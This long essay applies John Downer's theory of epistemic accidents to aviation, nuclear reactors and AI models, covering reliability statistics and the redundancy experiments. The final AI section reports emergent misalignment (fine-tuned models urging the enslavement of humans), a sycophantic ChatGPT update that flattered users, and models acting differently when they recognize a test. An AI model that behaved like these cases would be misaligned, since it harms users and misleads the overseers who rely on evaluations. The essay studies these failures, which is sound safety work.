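After a program has run for 1,000 hours without a failure, there is an even chance that it will fail in the next 1,000. An engineer who claims after such a test that the program will probably run for a million hours without failing must have been nearly that confident before the test began.

Correcting faults as they appear does not solve the problem either, because the faults that cause frequent failures tend to appear first. Littlewood and Strigini cite data on some large software systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running. A tester is very unlikely to encounter any given one of these faults, but a program may contain hundreds of them.

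Regulators have known this for decades. The aviation software standard of the 1980s described good practice instead of setting a numerical limit on software errors, because its drafters did not trust any method of estimating them. Johnson and Butler report in *Design for Validation* that the head of avionics at the British regulator conceded that his agency could not fully verify the software of the Airbus A320. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* notes a similar concession in IEC 61508, a safety standard that many industries use. Good practice may well produce excellent software, but following it does not show whether the software fails once in a billion hours or once in a million.

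Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, acknowledge that faster computers let engineers simulate far more operation than they could in 1993. But engineers then have to ask whether the simulation is realistic and whether the program that checks the answers is correct. Littlewood and Strigini also reject the idea, which others had attributed to them, that one numerical limit applies to all systems. A simple shutdown device with a few lines of code may allow much stronger reliability claims than an air traffic control network.

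### Why redundancy does not close the gap

Engineers cannot test a whole system for long enough to demonstrate very high reliability, so they test its parts and calculate the reliability of the whole. The mathematician John von Neumann showed in 1956 that a machine could be more reliable than its components if several of them did the same job and the majority decided the result. Such redundancy also gave engineers a way to claim levels of reliability that they could never measure.

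Butler and Finelli work through an example with three programs. Each has a one-in-a-million chance of giving a wrong answer on any run, and the system fails only if at least two are wrong together. If p is the chance that one program is wrong, and the programs fail independently, the chance of a system failure on one run is:

3p² − 2p³ ≈ 3p² = 3 × 10⁻¹²

If the three programs run once a second and fail independently, the chance of a failure in an hour is about one in 100 million. Without the assumption of independence, their chance of failure could be anywhere from zero to about one in 100, so the result depends almost entirely on what is assumed about how the programs fail together.

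The assumption that redundant copies fail independently is often reasonable for hardware that wears out. Engineers can put the copies in separate boxes, give them separate power supplies and shield them from outside interference. These measures don't protect against a design mistake that all the copies share, as the failure of Ariane 5's identical computers showed. Some engineers therefore proposed N-version programming, in which separate teams write different programs to the same specification and the system selects an answer by voting among their outputs.

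In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson tested whether separately written versions of a program fail independently. Students at two American universities wrote 27 versions of a program that read simulated radar data and decided whether to launch an interceptor missile. Knight and Leveson told the students not to discuss the work, and accepted a version only after it had passed 200 test cases. They then ran every version on a million randomly generated cases and compared the answers with those of an extensively tested reference program.

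The programs were good. Six never failed, and the average version failed about 700 times in a million tests. But two or more versions failed together in 1,255 cases, ten times the roughly 126 that their individual failure rates would predict if failures were independent. In two of the 1,255 cases, eight versions failed together.

The shared mistakes were understandable. Four programmers assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles was the same as comparing the angles, which is true in ordinary geometry but not when a computer rounds the numbers. Others, when checking whether three points lay on a straight line, forgot that the angle they formed could be 180 degrees as well as zero. Students at both universities made the same errors, so a shared teacher could not explain them. Knight and Leveson suggested that some parts of a problem may be harder than others, in which case competent people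 working separately will tend to make mistakes on the same parts.

The experiment does not show that extra versions are useless. Its counts of joint failures make it possible to estimate how three versions chosen at random would do if they voted:

| Arrangement | Failures per million cases |
|---|---|
| One version, on average | About 700 |
| Three versions voting, using the observed joint failures | About 37 |
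| Three versions voting, if failures were independent | About 1 |

Voting would make failures about 19 times rarer. But an engineer who assumed that failures were independent would expect them to be more than 600 times rarer, and would overestimate the system's reliability by a factor of more than 30.

Knight and Leveson cautioned that other programs might give different results. Their programmers were students, most with little professional experience, and the programs were at most about 1,000 lines long. Supporters of N-version programming criticized the experiment. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accused some of these critics of misdescribing it. According to Butler and Finelli, other experiments have also found more joint failures than would be expected if versions failed independently.

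Cost used to limit the method, since three programs cost about three times as much as one. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) reports that people are experimenting with it again because language models now write programs cheaply. These versions are not necessarily independent, since students at two universities made the same mistakes, and a single model that writes all the versions may well do so too.

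It would also be dangerous to test a few versions, see no joint failures and conclude that there will be none. Butler and Finelli suppose that each version fails once in 100,000 hours and that joint failures occur once in ten million hours. Engineers who ran the system for 100 years would most likely not see a joint failure. If they then assumed that the versions fail independently, they would calculate a failure rate about 300 times lower than the real one.

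Redundancy also requires a mechanism to compare the copies or switch between them. In *When Failure is an Option*, Downer points out that this mechanism needs to be as reliable as the system it manages. Engineers can duplicate it, but then they need another mechanism to manage the duplicates. A spare part can also fail unnoticed before it is needed. In 1995 the FAA criticized the 737's rudder control because a backup slide that the aircraft seldom used could break without anyone knowing.

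British nuclear regulators responded to these problems by limiting what a designer could claim. Under their guidelines, as Littlewood and Strigini reported in 1993, nobody could assume that safety-critical software would fail less than once in 10,000 demands. A plant that required better protection also needed a separate safety system. But by 2011, the planned protection system for a new British reactor, the EPR, had to fail no more than once in a billion demands. The limit for its predecessor at Sizewell B had been once in ten million. A designer might reach one in a billion by combining a system that fails once in 10,000 demands with another that fails once in 100,000, but only if a common cause made both fail no more often than the target allowed.

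### The chance that the calculation is wrong

A calculation can also be mistaken in ways its authors have not considered. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, give a formula for taking this into account. Let X be the catastrophe and A the claim that the argument behind the calculation is sound. The calculation supplies only P(X | A), the probability of catastrophe if the argument is sound. The probability that people actually want to know is:

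P(X) = P(X | A) P(A) + P(X | not A) P(not A)

Suppose that analysts calculate a one-in-a-billion chance that a system will fail in any given hour. There is a one-in-ten-thousand chance that their model is wrong, and if it is, the chance of failure is one in a thousand. Then:

P(X) = (10⁻⁹ × 0.9999) + (10⁻³ × 10⁻⁴) ≈ 1.01 × 10⁻⁷

The result is about one in ten million, a hundred times the calculated figure. Nearly all of it comes from the possibility that the model is wrong, so more precise calculations within the same model would hardly change it.

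Expert arguments may fail more often than one time in ten thousand. Ord and his colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between one in a thousand and one in a hundred biomedical papers if all papers received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. Papers can also contain serious errors and never be retracted. The comparison is loose, because an aircraft safety analysis is checked far more thoroughly than a typical medical paper, but the analysis would still have to be extremely reliable to justify ignoring the second term.

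Ord and colleagues acknowledge that the formula is hard to apply because nobody can accurately estimate how likely an argument is to be flawed, or how likely a catastrophe would be if the argument were flawed. But they say even crude estimates can show when a very small probability deserves little trust. They also recommend adding a second, independent argument, which helps for the same reason that a second, independent test does.

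The formula also helps explain why experience is so valuable. In the example, the model is either right or badly wrong. If it were badly wrong, the system would fail about once every thousand hours. Engineers can run a 10,000-hour test, and completing it without a failure would practically rule out the possibility that the model is badly wrong.

Smaller errors are harder to find. Suppose instead that there is a one-in-a-hundred chance that the model is wrong, and that if it is wrong, the system fails once in a million hours. The overall chance of failure is about one in 90 million per hour, or 11 times the official figure, and 10,000 hours of testing would hardly change this estimate. But 1,000 airliners would fly ten million hours in about three years. If the model were wrong, the fault would almost certainly have appeared by then, perhaps by causing an accident. If it had not, engineers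 could be much more confident in the model.

### How airliners became reliable

Downer's solution to the paradox is that aviation regulators actually base their reliability estimates on how earlier aircraft have performed, although their documents suggest that they predict reliability from tests and models. They satisfy themselves that the changes in a new design will not make it less reliable, then assume that it will be about as reliable as its predecessors.

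The method works only if three conditions hold. The first is vast service experience. Manufacturers sell airliners by the hundred or thousand, and airlines may fly them for up to 20 hours a day, so rare combinations of circumstances eventually occur. The second is that investigators study failures closely, sometimes spending years searching the ocean floor for wreckage, and engineers use the findings. Boeing, for example, collects lessons from service in an internal volume that its designers consult when they begin a new aircraft.

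The last condition is innovative restraint, Downer's name for keeping new designs close to old ones. (In 2017 he called it "design stability".) Lessons from accidents tend to be very specific. What engineers learned about rivets in an aluminium lap joint is of little use for a fuselage with no lap joints, so a manufacturer that changes its designs too freely loses much of what it learned from accidents. Downer thinks this is why airliners have looked so similar for nearly seventy years, even though a radically different shape might burn less fuel.

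In his article on the door plug, Downer describes the pursuit of reliability as a "march of nines". Each further nine, such as the step from 99.99 to 99.999 percent, requires engineers to deal with events ten times as rare. Tests and analysis are enough only for the first few nines. To achieve the rest, a company has to forgo profitable innovations for benefits it cannot measure, and no regulator can fully enforce this.

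Downer's account of how people came to know that airliners are safe is persuasive, but the evidence is less direct than he implies. He says the service record has confirmed the regulators' calculations. Yet 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years accumulate only about 100 million hours, a thirtieth of what the earlier formula requires to confirm one system's failure rate. The record is much better evidence about the average failure rate across systems. If each aircraft had 100 critical systems, the fleet would accumulate ten billion system-hours, enough to show that such systems typically meet the target, though one of them could still be considerably worse than the rest.

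Engineers can also combine the records of different aircraft, but then they have to judge which differences matter. In 1993, Littlewood and Strigini favoured changing designs in small steps, but noted that nobody had a convincing measure of how similar two pieces of software were. Even in mechanical structures, strengthening one part can shift the strain to another part not designed for it.

They also considered how much a good record can say about the next project. If a method has succeeded in all of n projects, and there is no other evidence, the estimated chance that it will succeed again is:

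(n + 1) / (n + 2)

After ten successes this is 11/12, or about 92 percent. Millions of flight hours can show that an old design is safe, but there have been far fewer successful modifications, so engineers know less about whether the next one will be safe. The 737 MAX was a modification of one of the most familiar airliners in the world, and its new software still caused two crashes. Innovative restraint reduces the number of untested beliefs in a design, but one that remains can still cause a disaster.

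### Composites and Concorde

Composite materials are a useful test of the theory because they replaced the metal engineers knew best. They make aircraft lighter, so manufacturers had strong commercial reasons to adopt them quickly. Downer says manufacturers nevertheless waited until military aircraft had used composites for decades, and did the same with electronic flight controls. Air forces accept more risk for better performance, so their experience gave airlines something like an unofficial test programme.

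The Boeing 787, which entered service in 2011, is about half composite by weight. Downer cites research by Rebecca Slayton and Graham Spinardi in which many aviation engineers regarded the move to composites as a radical innovation. He replies that the engineers' description doesn't prove the move was radical, and that their reaction shows how cautious the industry is. This reply is too convenient unless he specifies beforehand how much military experience with composites is enough, and how closely a fighter's wing has to resemble an airliner's fuselage.

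The 787's composite structure has done well so far. The first fatal crash of a 787 was in India in June 2025. The investigators' preliminary report found that the fuel switches for both engines had moved to cutoff just after takeoff, and it mentioned no structural failure. But the oldest 787s in airline service have flown for fewer years than the 737 that lost its roof in 1988, so they cannot yet show how composite fuselages will behave at that age.

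The 787's batteries are better evidence for Downer. Boeing used large lithium-ion batteries, which airlines had little experience with, and calculated that one would emit smoke less than once in ten million flight hours. In January 2013 two overheated within ten days, when the fleet had flown fewer than 100,000 hours, according to the NTSB. If Boeing's figure had been right, the chance of two or more such events in that many hours would have been about one in 20,000, so it is far more likely that the calculation was wrong. Regulators grounded the fleet for about three months, and Boeing redesigned the battery installation.

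Downer's own test is Concorde, the supersonic airliner that entered service in 1976. It flew at more than twice the speed of other airliners and needed unusual wings, landing gear, heat-resistant alloys and a nose that tilted so that the pilots could see the runway. It had only one fatal accident in 27 years, when an Air France aircraft crashed near Paris in July 2000. This sounds like an excellent record for such an innovative machine. But only 14 Concordes entered service, and Downer says that they made about 50,000 flights in total, against 232 million for the 737 over the same period. (His figure for the 737 seems too high, because it implies over 23,000 flights every day, but the contrast would be enormous even with a tenth as many.)

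By the same rule, even 50,000 flights without a crash would have shown only, with 95 percent confidence, that the risk was below about one in 17,000 per flight. So people who thought before 2000 that Concorde had proved itself exceptionally safe were mistaken.

Downer also says that the crash made Concorde at least ten times less reliable than conventional airliners. The record suggests that Concorde was more dangerous, but one accident is too few to show by how much. The true risk could have been anywhere between about one in 9,000 and one in two million flights. Still, if Concorde had been as safe as the flights in the 19,000-year estimate, the chance of any fatal crash in 50,000 flights would have been only about one in 200.

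It is less clear that a false belief caused the Paris crash. A tyre burst during takeoff, debris struck the wing, and leaking fuel caught fire. Burst tyres had damaged Concorde's fuel tanks before, including during a takeoff from Washington in 1979, so the danger had been known for two decades. Concorde supports Downer's view that a small fleet of unusual aircraft cannot demonstrate very high reliability, but the evidence that the Paris crash was an epistemic accident is weak.

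The Soviet supersonic airliner, the Tupolev Tu-144, was in passenger service for an even shorter time. It carried passengers for less than a year, on 55 flights, and two aircraft crashed during the programme.

### Why reactors are different

Downer concludes that aviation's success is no reason to trust claims that nuclear reactors are similarly reliable. People often compare the two. At a forum on nuclear energy and climate change, a manager who worked on infrastructure in China predicted that nuclear engineers could achieve the safety of air travel by similar methods. Downer replies that reactor engineers lack the conditions that made those methods work in aviation.

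About 400 power reactors were operating in 2011. Downer says that even if all of them had run without an accident since the beginning of the nuclear age, their total experience would be about ten times too small to demonstrate the reliability regulators require. His arithmetic is roughly right for a target of one failure in a billion hours. Four hundred reactors running for 60 years would accumulate about 210 million hours, a fourteenth of the three billion needed.

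Reactors also differ from one another much more than airliners do. Some use pressurized water for cooling, some let the water boil, and others use gas. Each type has gone through several generations, and builders adapt individual plants to local conditions such as earthquakes and floods. Lessons from one plant are therefore less useful at another. After Chernobyl and Fukushima, nuclear experts stressed that other plants had different designs. Downer notes that if these differences make an accident at one reactor poor evidence about the others, they also make its years of safe operation poor evidence about them.

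Reactor regulators therefore have to predict reliability from tests and models, which aviation regulators only appear to do. Downer infers that reactors are probably less reliable than the calculations suggest and more exposed to epistemic accidents than jetliners. In *Empires Built on Sand* (2021), he and the physicist M. V. Ramana extended this argument to nuclear regulation in general and called reactor safety assessments fundamentally implausible.

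The historical record supports part of this. Downer cites an estimate by Ramana of one serious meltdown every 3,000 reactor-years, and another estimate of one every 1,300 to 3,600. The NRC's usual benchmark for damage to a reactor core is no more than once in 10,000 reactor-years. By 2011 the world's power reactors had run for roughly 15,000 reactor-years, so at the benchmark rate there should have been about 1.5 meltdowns. If Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and the three reactors at Fukushima count as five separate events, the chance of at least that many was about 2 percent. But one tsunami caused all three Fukushima meltdowns, and if they count as one event, the total is three and the chance is about 19 percent. Counted that way, the record is not strong evidence against the benchmark.

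The record is weaker evidence that reactors are less reliable than jetliners. One meltdown in 3,000 reactor-years is about one in 26 million hours of operation. The 19,000-year estimate for air travel implies a risk of death of about one in ten million per flight, or one in 20 million hours if a flight lasts two hours. These measures are not strictly comparable. Human error or weather causes many air crashes, but operators and natural hazards also contributed to the meltdowns. The strongest reason to demand higher reliability from reactors is that a meltdown can contaminate a region for decades.

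### How reactor analysts can answer

Analysts who calculate reactor risks have several answers to Downer. One is that they do not usually treat the final number as proof that a plant is safe. In its 1995 policy on probabilistic risk assessment, the NRC said the method should complement traditional engineering rules and support defence in depth, meaning several successive barriers. George Apostolakis, a risk analyst who later became an NRC commissioner, argued in 2004 that such assessments should inform decisions but never be their only basis.

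This is a good defence of using the method to improve a plant. If analysts compare a reactor with and without an extra pump, many of their errors will affect both estimates similarly, so they may correctly conclude that the pump helps even if both numbers are wrong. But that defence does little to justify using the number to dismiss the possibility of disaster, as Downer says American officials did with a 1975 study, WASH-1400. A 1957 study had examined the consequences of a major accident, but after WASH-1400 officials treated such accidents as too improbable to analyse. They planned evacuations around small leaks, and at the time of Fukushima the NRC's models could predict the spread of fallout only to 50 miles.

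WASH-1400 also provides some evidence for the analysts. It found that small leaks and human errors contributed more to the risk than the large pipe breaks that regulators had focused on. Four years later, a small leak and the operators' response to it led to the meltdown at Three Mile Island. A model can therefore direct attention to the right danger even if its final probability is unreliable.

Analysts can also point out that there is more relevant operating experience with reactors than Downer's count of whole plants suggests. Different plants use similar pumps, valves and diesel generators, and engineers have recorded how often these fail. These records make failure estimates for individual parts much better. But a meltdown usually requires several failures together, and those estimates do not show how often a flood or a maintenance error will disable all the generators at once.

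A damaged core does not always harm the public. At Three Mile Island, the containment building held nearly all of the radioactive material. An airliner has no equivalent protection if its structure fails in flight. Downer's comparison focuses on how often the machine fails, so it underrates barriers that limit the harm. But such barriers failed at Fukushima, so analysts cannot assume that they will always work.

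Small modular reactors might eventually meet some of Downer's conditions, since manufacturers hope to build many nearly identical units in factories. In May 2025 the NRC approved a 77-megawatt version of one designed by the American company NuScale. If 1,000 identical units ran for 30 years without core damage, their 30,000 reactor-years would be just enough to show with 95 percent confidence that the rate of core damage was below one in 10,000 reactor-years. To show that the rate was below one in a billion hours, the same 1,000 units would have to run for about 342 years without core damage.

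Operators would learn much sooner about common faults and could correct them in every unit, as airlines do across a fleet. But an undiscovered fault would also affect every unit, and the first units would have to run before anyone had that experience. Downer's argument is therefore a reason to build new reactors slowly at first, keep the design the same, and place them where people could tolerate a serious accident.

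## AI systems whose developers do not fully understand them

Developers of AI models release a system to enormous numbers of people at once and change it again within months, which is almost the reverse of what Downer's argument implies for new reactors. They also start with less knowledge than reactor engineers, who can say what every valve is for. Nobody can yet explain the purpose of most of the numbers inside a large language model.

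Downer has turned to AI in recent years. His University of Bristol staff profile, *Professor John Downer*, lists work on AI transparency and on regulating autonomous systems whose functions change over time. In *When Abstraction Fails*, a talk abstract circulated by Quercia, Downer argues that the assumptions behind models and bench tests are most likely to fail under novelty, extremity or scale. Many AI systems involve all three, but the talk's worked example is civil aviation.

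### Behaviour that nobody specified

Boeing's engineers drew the 737's lap joint and decided what each part of it should do. The developers of a language model write a program that trains the model, and choose the examples. The program then adjusts billions of numbers, called parameters, until the model's answers resemble the ones in the examples. When developers train a model on sample answers, they try to make this quantity small:

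L(θ) = (1/n) × [ℓ(f(x₁; θ), y₁) + … + ℓ(f(xₙ; θ), yₙ)]

Here θ stands for the parameters, xᵢ for a prompt, yᵢ for the answer the developers want, f(xᵢ; θ) for the model's output, and ℓ for the size of the error. The formula covers only the n examples, so two models can have the same L and still respond very differently to other prompts. This is a practical case of underdetermination, since the training results fit more than one way of behaving and developers have to find out which one their model has.

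Macrae (2022), in *Learning from the Failure of Autonomous and Intelligent Systems*, describes a model that researchers built to help decide which pneumonia patients to admit to hospital. It rated patients who also had asthma as lower risk because they had better outcomes in the training data. The model had learned this pattern correctly, but acting on it would have been dangerous, because these patients did better as a result of hospitals sending them straight to intensive care.

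It is also hard to find such a mistake by looking inside a large model. Schliesser (2026), in *On Humphreys opacity reverse engineering and social externalities of LLMs*, defines opacity as the inability of a responsible person to follow, in time to be useful, the steps from a known input to a desirable output. By this definition, a process can be opaque even if every step is recorded. A developer can print every parameter of a model and still not know why it gave a certain answer.

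The contrast with aircraft is a matter of degree, because nobody specified how aluminium cracks either. But Boeing's engineers had a theory of cracking, which they could use to predict roughly what would happen between one test and the next. Developers of language models have much less theory to guide them.

### Macrae's reading of the Uber crash

Macrae's article on the 2018 crash of Uber's self-driving car is the most detailed attempt to apply Downer's ideas to an AI accident. The victim, Elaine Herzberg, was pushing her bicycle across the road, and the car's sensors detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software repeatedly reclassified her as a vehicle, a bicycle or something else, and each time it lost the record of her movement that it needed to predict her path. It also did not account for the possibility that a pedestrian away from a crossing might be trying to cross.

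With 1.2 seconds left, the software detected an emergency. Uber had programmed it to wait one second before acting so that false alarms would not subject passengers to too much hard braking. Uber had also disabled Volvo's built-in emergency brake, which would probably have prevented the death. The company relied on a human operator to step in. She had looked away from the road 23 times in the previous three minutes, and records indicate that her phone was streaming a television programme.

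Macrae finds several causes that he calls epistemic. One is "learning lag", when a company operates its machines faster than it can study the surprises they produce. Staff reportedly left some near misses unreviewed for days, including one in which a car drove on the pavement, until an experienced manager pursued them. The manager thought the company had too few people to analyse a fleet of that size, and a few days before the crash he advised it not to drive the cars more than necessary. Macrae's general rule is that "operational activity should be scaled to epistemic capacity".

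The rule is a good one, but the crash was not an epistemic accident in Downer's sense, which requires that people had good grounds for their false belief. Uber's operators regularly met pedestrians crossing outside crosswalks, and the company trained them to watch for this. The accident also had little to do with the difficulty of understanding trained models, since engineers had chosen the one-second delay, the disabled brake and the reliance on one operator. Macrae uses "epistemic" more broadly than Downer, to include any failure to gather, share or use knowledge.

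The crash also bears on Downer's claims about service experience. Uber's cars had driven the test circuit about 50,000 times, but the company learned little about jaywalkers because it did not closely examine the cars' encounters with them.

Two cases from 2025 involve language models and raise the question of opacity more directly. Macrae's article predates both, and the researchers and company involved did not describe the cases in Downer's terms, so the verdicts on them are not Macrae's or Downer's.

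### Emergent misalignment

Fine-tuning is extra training that adapts an already trained model to a particular purpose. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for help with computer code, each paired with an answer that contained an undisclosed security flaw. Nothing in the data concerned ethics, politics or people. Yet the fine-tuned model sometimes said that AI should enslave humans, or gave malicious advice on unrelated subjects. It gave misaligned answers about 20 percent of the time on eight questions the researchers had selected, while the original GPT-4o gave none.

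The researchers also trained a model on the same flawed code but changed the requests, so that the user asked for insecure code to teach a class on security. This model did not become broadly malicious, so the code alone could not explain the effect. It seemed to matter that the assistant in the original examples was harming users who had not asked for flawed code.

Betley and colleagues found the effect by accident. Before publishing it, they gave other researchers a list of possible experimental results that included the real ones, and asked how surprising each would be. The respondents found the real results highly surprising. This is better evidence than most accident investigators can get, because the respondents answered before they knew which results were real. But they were judging results that someone had already thought of, which is easier than predicting them unprompted.

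OpenAI's researchers soon found that the effect also occurs outside code. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) produced it by training models on bad advice about health, law, car maintenance and several other subjects. After training on wrong advice about cars, GPT-4o suggested a bank robbery when asked for quick ways to make money. Subtly wrong advice had a slightly stronger effect than obviously wrong advice, so removing conspicuous errors from the training data may not be enough to protect a model.

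The effect also appeared when Wang and colleagues used reinforcement learning, which scores a model's answers instead of giving it answers to copy. A score contains far less information than thousands of written examples, so they infer that training may produce broad misbehaviour easily because the model already contains something like it.

To look for this, they used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks a model's internal activity into features, some of which correspond to recognizable ideas. They compared 2.1 million features before and after the bad training, selected 1,000 that had become more active, and narrowed these to ten that strongly controlled the misbehaviour. The most important was active on text about morally dubious characters, and they called it the "toxic persona" feature. They tested its influence by changing the model's internal activity h:

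h′ = h + αd

Here d is the direction associated with the feature and α is the strength of the change. A positive α made the original GPT-4o misbehave, and a negative α suppressed misbehaviour in the badly trained models. This is stronger evidence than a correlation, because the behaviour changed when the researchers changed the feature.

Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found similar features in four models whose parameters anyone can download. Strengthening a single feature made well-behaved models misbehave up to 62 percent of the time. The researchers then searched a million web documents of the kind used for training and traced the features to recurring stories about villains, domination and harmful agency.

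The explanation is still incomplete. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) used a model's internal activity before the bad training to predict how badly it would answer each question afterwards. They could explain between 20 and 50 percent of the variation. They also trained models on real answers about chemistry from a question-and-answer website. The most downvoted answers caused broad misalignment, and the most upvoted ones also did, to a lesser extent. Wang and colleagues had found that natural human-written data caused the problem only if the original model was slightly misaligned or the fine-tuned one had become slightly incoherent. The two groups used different models and measures, so it is not yet clear which data are safe.

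Emergent misalignment exposed a false belief that narrow training has mostly narrow effects, though it was not an accident, since it happened in a laboratory and harmed nobody. Developers had reasonable grounds for the belief, because they routinely fine-tuned models for particular jobs and the models did not turn malicious. Zhang and colleagues cite some evidence against it, from 2023 work in which even harmless fine-tuning weakened a model's safety training. But nobody seems to have predicted from this that a fine-tuned model might express, unprompted, a wish to enslave people, which is very different from becoming worse at refusing dangerous requests.

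This case is the closest of the AI cases here to Downer's idea. If a company had released such a model in 2024 and it had hurt someone, the accident might well have been epistemic. The same accident would not be epistemic now, because the mistake has been public since February 2025.

### The sycophantic update

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT that made the model sycophantic. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse, which raised concerns about their mental health. OpenAI finished the release on Friday 25 April. By Sunday it was clear that something was wrong, and on Monday the company began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

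The update combined several changes, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. People sometimes prefer answers that agree with them. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

The company had checked the update in several ways before releasing it:

| Check | What OpenAI reports |
|---|---|
| Automated tests of behaviour | Generally good results |
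| Trial with a small number of users | They seemed to like the model |
| Hands-on sessions with expert testers | Some felt that the behaviour was slightly off, and some were concerned about its tone and style |
| A specific test for sycophancy | None existed |

OpenAI released an update that had good test results, although its testers had a few subjective doubts. It later called this decision "the wrong call". The software developer Willison (2025), in *2nd May 2025*, considers it the biggest mistake, because the company trusted its measurements over its testers' judgement.

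OpenAI falsely believed that good results on these tests meant the model would behave acceptably. It had real evidence for this belief, but the evidence had an obvious gap, because the tests did not check for sycophancy. The company had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, and its published principles for model behaviour explicitly discouraged it. It had researchers working on related problems, but had not added their work to its pre-release checks. OpenAI therefore can't easily claim that it had good grounds for thinking the model wasn't sycophantic.

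Downer might answer that the testers' doubts look important only in hindsight. He would have a point, because the testers did not say that the model was sycophantic, and OpenAI does not report how often testers have vague doubts about updates that turn out well. If they have doubts about nearly every update, their doubts about this one were weak evidence of a problem. But the episode was mostly a missed warning, because OpenAI could easily have delayed the release for a week and asked the testers what was bothering them.

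It also partly resembles a normal accident, since OpenAI says that each change had looked beneficial on its own and the trouble may have come from combining them. *Artificial Intelligence Accidents Waiting to Happen?* (2023) applies Perrow's theory to AI on similar grounds, arguing that AI systems are already highly complex and will increasingly interact with one another. Perrow's theory explains why testing the changes separately was not enough, but not why OpenAI missed the problem when it tested them together in the finished update.

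### Models that can recognize a test

A jet engine responds to a dead chicken the same way whether or not anyone is testing it. A language model may respond differently during a test, because its answer depends on the wording of the prompt, and the wording can reveal that the prompt is a test.

In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Joe Needham and colleagues asked models to tell tests from real use in a set of 1,000 prompts and transcripts. Given a random test and a random real conversation, the best model would rate the test as more test-like 83 percent of the time, compared with 92 percent for people and 50 percent for guessing. The *International AI Safety Report* of February 2026, which an international group of experts wrote for governments, found that it had become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use.

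A model that recognizes a test may or may not behave differently as a result. In September 2025, Anthropic reported an experiment in which researchers suppressed internal features of its model Claude Sonnet 4.5 that are associated with recognizing tests. The model then misbehaved somewhat more often in some cases, so at least some of its good behaviour in those tests seems to have depended on treating them as tests.

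Some invented figures show why this is worse than an ordinary sampling error. Suppose a model misbehaves in b of the conversations that it treats as real, and never in those it recognizes as tests. If it recognizes a fraction a of the tests, the rate that developers measure will approach:

(1 − a) × b

If b is one in 1,000 and a is 90 percent, they will measure about one in 10,000. Running ten times as many tests of the same kind will make this estimate more precise, but it will still be about a tenth of b.

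This is the problem of relevance again, but here the factor that matters may be that the model is being tested, which is difficult to remove. Developers can make tests more realistic by basing them on real conversations, but they still have to judge whether the model can distinguish the tests from real use.

Developers have less reason to rely on good test results alone than they did in 2023, because researchers have since published evidence that models can recognize tests. Nothing suggests that test recognition caused the sycophancy problem, which OpenAI's tests could have missed just because none of them measured sycophancy.

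Developers also cannot design tests to represent uses they don't know about. *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (2025) contrasts traditional safety engineering, which assesses a machine in a known setting such as a certain type of road, with work on the most advanced AI models, which typically extends beyond any particular use. The FAA can debate which birds to fire into an engine because it knows that the engine will encounter birds in flight. OpenAI, however, wrote after the April update that it had only recently recognized how many people used ChatGPT for deeply personal advice.

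### Whether experience can accumulate

Language models gain service experience far faster than airliners, at least by volume. When OpenAI withdrew the update, 500 million people were using ChatGPT every week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. If each had one conversation in a week and none went disastrously wrong, the company could be 95 percent confident that the risk of such a failure was below about one in 170 million per conversation.

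The calculation assumes that somebody would notice a disaster. This is much easier when an aircraft crashes than when a person makes a bad decision after a flattering conversation, because the person may never connect the two. Some harms also take time to appear, so a billion conversations in a model's first week will reveal little about whether it makes people emotionally dependent over a year.

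Airlines also flew much the same 737 for decades, while OpenAI released five major updates to GPT-4o in ChatGPT in less than a year, roughly one every ten weeks. Each update involved new training. By the logic of innovative restraint, experience with a model that changes every ten weeks might still accumulate if each version behaved much like the last.

Small changes to a model do not reliably have small effects. Betley's group changed GPT-4o's general character with 6,000 examples, a tiny amount compared with its original training. Wang and colleagues reversed the damage from training on insecure code with only 200 harmless examples. OpenAI expected its April update to be fairly subtle, and concluded afterwards that there is no such thing as a small launch. If this is right, developers of language models can hardly practise innovative restraint, because nobody can tell in advance which changes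 are modest. An aircraft engineer who moves a row of rivets can't be certain of the result either, but the change is much less likely to affect the landing gear.

Developers can keep some of what they learn. OpenAI said it was adding sycophancy tests to its release process, and it can run them on every later model, however different. Like the book of lessons that Boeing's designers consult, such tests protect mainly against problems that developers have already seen.

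*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) notes that aviation, nuclear power and other dangerous industries built their methods over decades of operation and accidents. It draws from them qualities that a reliable system should have, including repeatable behaviour and predictable failures. Standards for flight software, for example, require the same input to produce the same output. Language models usually answer with some randomness, so developers cannot adopt those standards unchanged.

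### One model, many copies

Everyone who uses the same version of a model uses the same parameters, so given the same kind of prompt, its copies will tend to make the same kind of mistake everywhere from the moment of release. Fifty aircraft that share a badly designed joint will not all fail on the same day, because they differ in age, climate and workmanship, whereas copies of a model do not age or corrode.

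Macrae (2021), in *From Blade Runners to Tin Kickers*, warns that a bias in a widely used diagnostic system could affect the care of many patients. Suppose 100 hospitals each choose a different system, and each system has an independent 1 percent chance of overlooking a certain disease. On average, one hospital will have the problem, and doctors may discover it because its results differ from those of the other 99. If all 100 hospitals use the same system, the average is still one, but there is a 1 percent chance that all of them overlook the disease, and doctors would then have no results from a different system to compare with their own.

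Using models from several companies protects against errors less than one might expect, because the models often make the same ones. Elliot Kim and colleagues compared the mistakes of several hundred models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025). On one set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time. The more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when different companies had built them. Knight and Leveson found similar correlations in students' programs in 1986. Language models have an additional source of shared errors, because developers train many of them on overlapping text.

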